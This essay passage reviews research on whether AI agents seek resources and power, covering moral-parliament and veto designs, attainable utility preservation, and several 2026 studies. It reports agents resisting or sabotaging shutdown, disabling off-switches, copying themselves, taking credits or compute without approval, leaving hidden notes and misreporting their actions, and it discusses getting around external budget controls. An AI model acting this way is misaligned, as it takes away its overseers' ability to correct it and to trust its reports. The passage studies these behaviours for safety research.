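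In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. The theory she finds most plausible, with 40 percent of her credence, permits only the pork pie. The other three theories object to pork, and one of them, which has 10 percent of her credence, also objects strongly to clams. No theory strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it.

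This kind of compromise helps when the theories disagree. If every theory ranks taking a better-paid job above keeping the old one, no delegate has a reason to vote for keeping the old job.

A theory that opposes wealth gives the delegates something to bargain over. Suppose it has 10 percent of the delegates, and values refusing the better-paid job at 10 and taking it at 0. The other theories value taking it at 10 and refusing it at 0. Without a deal, the majority expects 9 and the minority expects 1. They could instead agree to take the job and give away part of the salary, which might be worth 9.5 to the majority and 5 to the minority. The agent would then still acquire money, but keep less of it.

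A parliament can also miss acquisitions that all its theories favour. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if it makes decisions one at a time, it may make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Deciding everything at once would avoid this, but they think it would be far too complex to give much practical guidance.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) replace the vote with a version of the Nash rule that weights each theory by the agent's credence in it. An option is eligible only if no theory ranks it below the disagreement point.

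The choice of disagreement point can decide whether the agent acquires anything. Suppose an agent has 99 percent credence in a theory that favours wealth and 1 percent in one that opposes it, and can choose by lottery. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the second theory already gets its preferred outcome and can block any acquisition. If the disagreement point instead gives each theory its worst available outcome, the agent acquires the wealth with 99 percent probability.

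Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear which disagreement point to use, because the theories don't literally bargain. They tentatively prefer a version of the rival view that an agent should maximise the average of the theories' values, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. That average also rises if an acquisition is better according to every theory.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version of the moral parliament in which each theory's representative gets a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The representative of a theory with 30 percent credence would get $300 of a $1,000 windfall, so most representatives would have a direct reason to want the windfall.

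### Vetoes and budgets

Designers could add a member whose score falls when the agent acquires resources, like the austere member that dislikes owning machines. But that member doesn't necessarily get a veto, even if the agent maximizes the minimum score. Suppose two other members each score 2 and the austere member scores 5. If an acquisition would raise the other two to 4 and lower the austere member to 3, the minimum would rise from 2 to 3, so the agent would go ahead.

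Designers could create a veto by subtracting each member's score for doing nothing from its score for the proposed action, then taking the minimum of the differences. Doing nothing then scores 0 and the acquisition scores −2, so the agent refuses it. The veto still depends on the austere member correctly identifying resources. If it only counts machines, the agent could collect passwords or favours without triggering the veto.

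A fixed budget is simpler. If the agent may use at most ten servers, an eleventh is worth nothing to it, whatever its members want. The agent still has a reason to use all ten and to look for resources that the budget doesn't cover. If a billing system outside the agent enforces the budget, the agent would also gain by getting around that system if it could. It gains nothing from changing the billing system if its own objective rules out every plan that uses more than ten servers.

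### Penalising gains as well as losses

A more general approach is Turner's penalty for changing an agent's ability to complete other tasks, which is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed it for agents whose reward function might be wrong. They subtract the penalty from the agent's usual reward, R:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

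Here s is the current state, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. These values are much like the utilities that each member of a coalition could attain individually.

Suppose AUP uses two other goals to calculate its penalty, and the agent could get 10 points for either one if it did nothing now. Acquiring a server would raise these values to 13 and 12. The penalty is the total change, 5, divided by the total for doing nothing, 20, and multiplied by λ, which gives 0.25λ. Breaking a server and lowering the values to 7 and 8 would incur the same penalty. AUP therefore discourages the agent from making every goal more attainable, whereas an ensemble favors actions that raise every member's score.

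An agent about to be switched off could greatly increase what it can attain by disabling the switch. A penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage this, so the agent is also penalised for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated goals.

| The agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Penalty for losses only | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
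| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agents in the last two columns had a perfect model of their world and could look nine steps ahead. A model-free version of AUP compared actions only one step ahead and failed the off-switch test. If it did nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling the switch immediately seemed to change little. For a goal of staying switched on, the two choices were worth 250 and 249 points, so the penalty reflected only a one-point difference.

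The strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to set. If λ is too low, the agent causes side effects. With λ above 1, the agents in these worlds never finished their task, because finishing ended the episode and removed their ability to pursue any other goal. AUP also never penalizes doing nothing, which would be a poor rule for an agent driving a car.

An agent may be able to reduce the penalty by growing gradually. Raising the total from 20 to 40 in one step incurs a penalty of λ, but four steps of 5 incur a total of about 0.76λ, because the formula divides each successive gain by a larger total. Designers could avoid this by dividing by a fixed number instead.

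Turner later wrote that his dissertation, which developed AUP further, doesn't offer a reliable way to prevent power-seeking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other kinds of scores and adjusts λ as the agent acts, which guarantees a long-run limit on how often undesirable outcomes happen. This limit is useful when mistakes are small and frequent, but less so if a single acquisition could give the agent enough power to resist correction.

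## Does agreement that resources are useful mean that they will be pursued?

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one because it would take too much of his time and he might fail. Similarly, every member of a coalition might be glad to have a million dollars, yet someone might veto every available way of getting it.

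Gallow warns that talk of "incentives" hides this difference. Saying that an agent has an incentive to get resources can mean that having them would help it, or that trying to get them is worthwhile on balance. It is easier to show that the resources would help, but to predict what the agent will do, we have to know whether the attempt is worthwhile.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims:

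- Goal realisation: some things, such as resources, would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Goal realisation is a claim about one goal at a time, but an agent usually has several and may not sacrifice the rest for one of them. Catastrophic goal pursuit adds a claim about how far the agent will go. Thorstad uses money as an example. He hopes to be paid every month, but few people would rob a bank for money, and fewer still want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy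 its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

### Scruples about the means

Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In a coalition, only one member might hold those values.

Suppose the prime searcher and the weather forecaster are in a coalition with a member who wants to fund a village school but objects to theft. All three would benefit equally from some extra money. The table shows how each way of getting it would change their utilities, with two versions of the third member's objection. Going against the objection subtracts 50 from that member's utility.

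| Way of getting the money | Each of the other two | Third member, if it objects only to the coalition stealing | Third member, if it also objects to paying a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob a bank | +10 | −40 | −40 |
| Pay a thief to rob it | +9 | +9 | −41 |
| Take paid work | +6 | +6 | +6 |

The third member vetoes the robbery in both versions, but it still wants the money and votes for the paid work. Without the paid work, a member with the broader scruple would leave the coalition with nothing, while one with the narrower scruple would approve hiring the thief. So to predict what the coalition will do, we need to know which methods are available and exactly what the member objects to.

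The third member can veto the robbery, as the austere member vetoed the servers, even if the others would gain more than it would lose. It would agree only if the loot were worth more than 50 to it, much as Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples. But the veto helps only before the robbery, because the other two could later refuse to give the money back, as with the free piano.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes how an agent would get power from what it would gain by having it. He suggests comparing the agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Her choice depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she would want the money if she had to live on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears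 getting caught.

Carlsmith argues that scruples about the path matter less for an AI system powerful enough to take over the world easily in many different ways, because it will probably find a way that its scruples allow. Having many options could also weaken vetoes within a coalition. If each method of acquiring a resource had an independent 5 percent chance of satisfying every member, a coalition with one method would probably be stuck, but one with 100 methods would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that passed. An objection to the outcome is more robust, because a member that doesn't want the coalition to rule anyone will veto every method, however gentle.

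### Would a misaligned agent go that far?

Thorstad examines a common argument for catastrophic goal pursuit, which is that people will soon build many misaligned agents and that misaligned agents will seize power. An agent is misaligned if its goals are undesirable from a human point of view, so a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The argument requires agents that care far too little about humanity losing control, or that care enough about something else to outweigh this loss.

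There is good evidence that training can produce the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were later many keys around, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

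That exchange shows that a model can recognise an unacceptable plan. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had tools and a task to finish, since an agent can understand a rule and still break it. Thorstad's point about the size of the error is stronger. Examples of agents with slightly wrong goals don't show that future agents will care little enough about humanity to sacrifice it.

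Thorstad (2024) also doubts that the formal results fill this gap. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he argues that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent strips resources from regions it doesn't care about, tells us little about agents that care about humanity. He compares the agent in the model to himself grinding coffee beans every morning, since he cares little for their welfare. If the agent's designers gave the region where humans live a high weight, the same theorems would predict that the agent would move resources into that region.

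Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a partial answer. In their toy universe, even an agent that cares about the human region rearranges it to suit its own idea of a good state, which may not be what the people there want. Thorstad considers this possibility important but says the theorems don't show that it is likely. That seems right, because whether designers can specify what people want depends on training, which the toy universe doesn't include.

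Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents will take resources at others' expense. Even an agent whose goal is to save the whales can want to be in a good position to achieve it. He also finds it odd to use simple reinforcement learning, which captures only part of how people think, to model an agent clever enough to overpower humanity.

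### What random desires predict

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. For each complete way the world could go, he randomly draws a number for how much Sia wants it. The draws are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. With three options, it has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing any given one.

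He does find three biases, one of which is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose an option with a certain result or either of two gambles, each of which leads to one of four equally likely results, and all nine results are different. If the values Sia places on the results all follow the same bell curve, Sia chooses the certain option 40 percent of the time and each gamble 30 percent. A gamble's value is the average of four results' values, so it tends to be close to the middle of the curve. The certain option is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

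Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose between outcomes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It has two ways to do well if it keeps its desires and only one if it changes them. If we draw the values of all three results from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia sees a different prize on each of five days and has to take exactly one, it takes the first only if that is its favourite of the five, so it passes up the first prize 80 percent of the time.

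None of these is a bias towards resources as such, or even towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing can lead to more choices, Sia is more likely to play if its desires are random. Gallow also warns that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

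Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions largely because they count outcomes differently. In the inclusion argument, an agent that gains money can still reach its old outcomes by ignoring the money. Gallow counts eating a pepperoni pizza with money in the bank and eating one without it as different worlds. He draws their values independently, so a random agent could love one and hate the other.

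That independence seems too strong for most agents we are likely to meet. Someone who wants a pepperoni pizza usually wants it whether or not they have savings, and if similar worlds have similar values, extra resources should look useful more often than Gallow's result suggests. But Tarsney's inclusion is too strong in the other direction, because it requires the old outcomes to remain exactly available. Gallow is right that the answer depends on what real agents want and what choices they face.

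### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would be almost as valuable to an agent as getting its favourite outcome for sure. The agent might therefore give up a lot or take large risks to gain it.

Suppose an agent's favourite outcome is worth 1 to it and a failed attempt to gain power is worth 0. If it has a 90 percent chance of gaining absolute power, and doesn't object to the attempt itself, it will try whenever its life without power is worth less than 0.9. In a world with strong rivals, it might have only a 30 percent chance of gaining a limited amount of power worth 0.6. It would then try only if its life without power were worth less than 0.18.

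A coalition's temptation to seize power also depends on whether its members can share the result. If two members want incompatible things and would toss a coin for control, with winning worth 1 and losing worth 0, a 90 percent chance of absolute power is worth only 0.45 to each. If their goals concern separate parts of the world, the same chance might be worth nearly 0.9 to both. Carlsmith similarly raises the possibility that separate AI systems with different long-term goals might agree to seize power together because each expects the deal to serve its own goals.

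Tarsney also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. Since this dislike could be arbitrarily strong, we can't be certain that an agent will seek power even when doing so would expand its options in every direction.

Suppose power is worth 0.3 to an agent as a means and, as Tarsney suggests, the agent is as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to dislike it. If those feelings are equally likely to add any amount between −1 and 1 to power's value, the agent will seek power 65 percent of the time. But a coalition of ten such agents, each with independent feelings and a veto, will seek power only 1.3 percent of the time.

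Tarsney doesn't estimate how likely real agents are to seek power, but he notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would do so is more than enough to worry about. This is a fair reply to anyone who is reassured because a bias toward seeking power is not a guarantee of it, although neither his theorems nor Gallow's show that the chance is that high.

### What language-model agents do

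Experiments can test whether current AI systems behave this way. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) discusses tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted shutdown, misreported what they had done and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behaviour to the agents having a goal, tools and an understanding of their situation, rather than a survival instinct. But these tests put the agents in adversarial situations, and some of the results may have simpler explanations. In one case, models sabotaged their own shutdown while solving maths problems, and later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour.

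Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid these problems with seven ordinary office tasks. In one, an agent has to stop a cloud service from running out of money. It can scale the service down and ask for a larger budget, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, it can run a job on an account that has more computing power but wasn't assigned to it, disable the controls that are about to shut down its machine, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

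They gave ten models eight versions of each task, three times each, for 1,680 runs. The versions differed in whether anyone was watching, how clear the rules were, how much was at stake, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official route worked. A program checked what the agent had done, so the scores didn't rely on the agent's own account. After adjusting two results based on the logs, they counted 86 runs (5.1 percent) in which an agent took a shortcut.

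Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

So agents were more likely to take a shortcut when they couldn't finish the task without it, as the instrumental explanation predicts. But the credits and accounts served a task that someone had assigned. An agent that puts too much weight on finishing its task would behave the same way, even if it had no interest in resources for anything else. The 5.1 percent also includes versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it isn't a rate of rule-breaking.

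An agent may also collect something that is no use to it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to move through a small maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. Another maze had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up that key 67 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the key collecting might mistake it for a plan to gain options.

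Training can raise or lower the rate. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B-Think through the later stages of its training. These stages used example answers, then preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. At each stage, the researchers gave the model the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking, copying itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed such behaviour.

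| Stage of training | Answers judged to show the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 of 76 (25 percent) |
| After learning from preferences | 29 of 76 (38 percent) |
| Early in reinforcement learning, at its highest | 35 of 76 (46 percent) |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 (12 percent) |

The figure for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 36 percent after learning from examples to 22 percent at the end. Some prompts used overtly harmful language, so Alparslan and colleagues removed the part of the scores that a simple linear method could link to it. The smaller model's overall fall did not change.

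The peak is less certain than the fall. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of answers at the peak, compared with 88 percent at the end. Some prompts encouraged the behaviour they were meant to test. One was a question about how the model would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps people might not immediately notice. The scores also measure only what the model wrote, not whether it had a lasting goal or would have acted on its words. Alparslan and colleagues point out that checking a maths answer gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources, so other kinds of reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

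Results like these could not refute Tarsney's theorems, which describe what an agent will do if it maximises expected utility and its options have a certain structure. A model that refuses a useful shortcut may care about the rule, may not have noticed the shortcut, or may not maximise expected utility. Experiments can show how often particular systems behave as we would expect from the theorems. They can also test the explanation by varying only how useful a resource is.

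### Testing a coalition

None of these experiments tests a unanimity rule, because in each one a single agent decides what to do and no agent with a different goal can veto it.

A simple test would give two agents different tasks on a shared server and let either refuse an upgrade. The agents could be Alice and Bob, who need memory and processing power in different proportions. If the experimenters told them that the Nash rule would divide the upgraded server, Bob should refuse extra processing power, because he would run fewer tasks. If the experimenters guaranteed that he could still run his present four tasks, he should have no reason to refuse. An upgrade that neither agent could use would serve as a control. If both agents voted for it anyway, their votes for useful upgrades would be poor evidence that they had worked out what they would gain.
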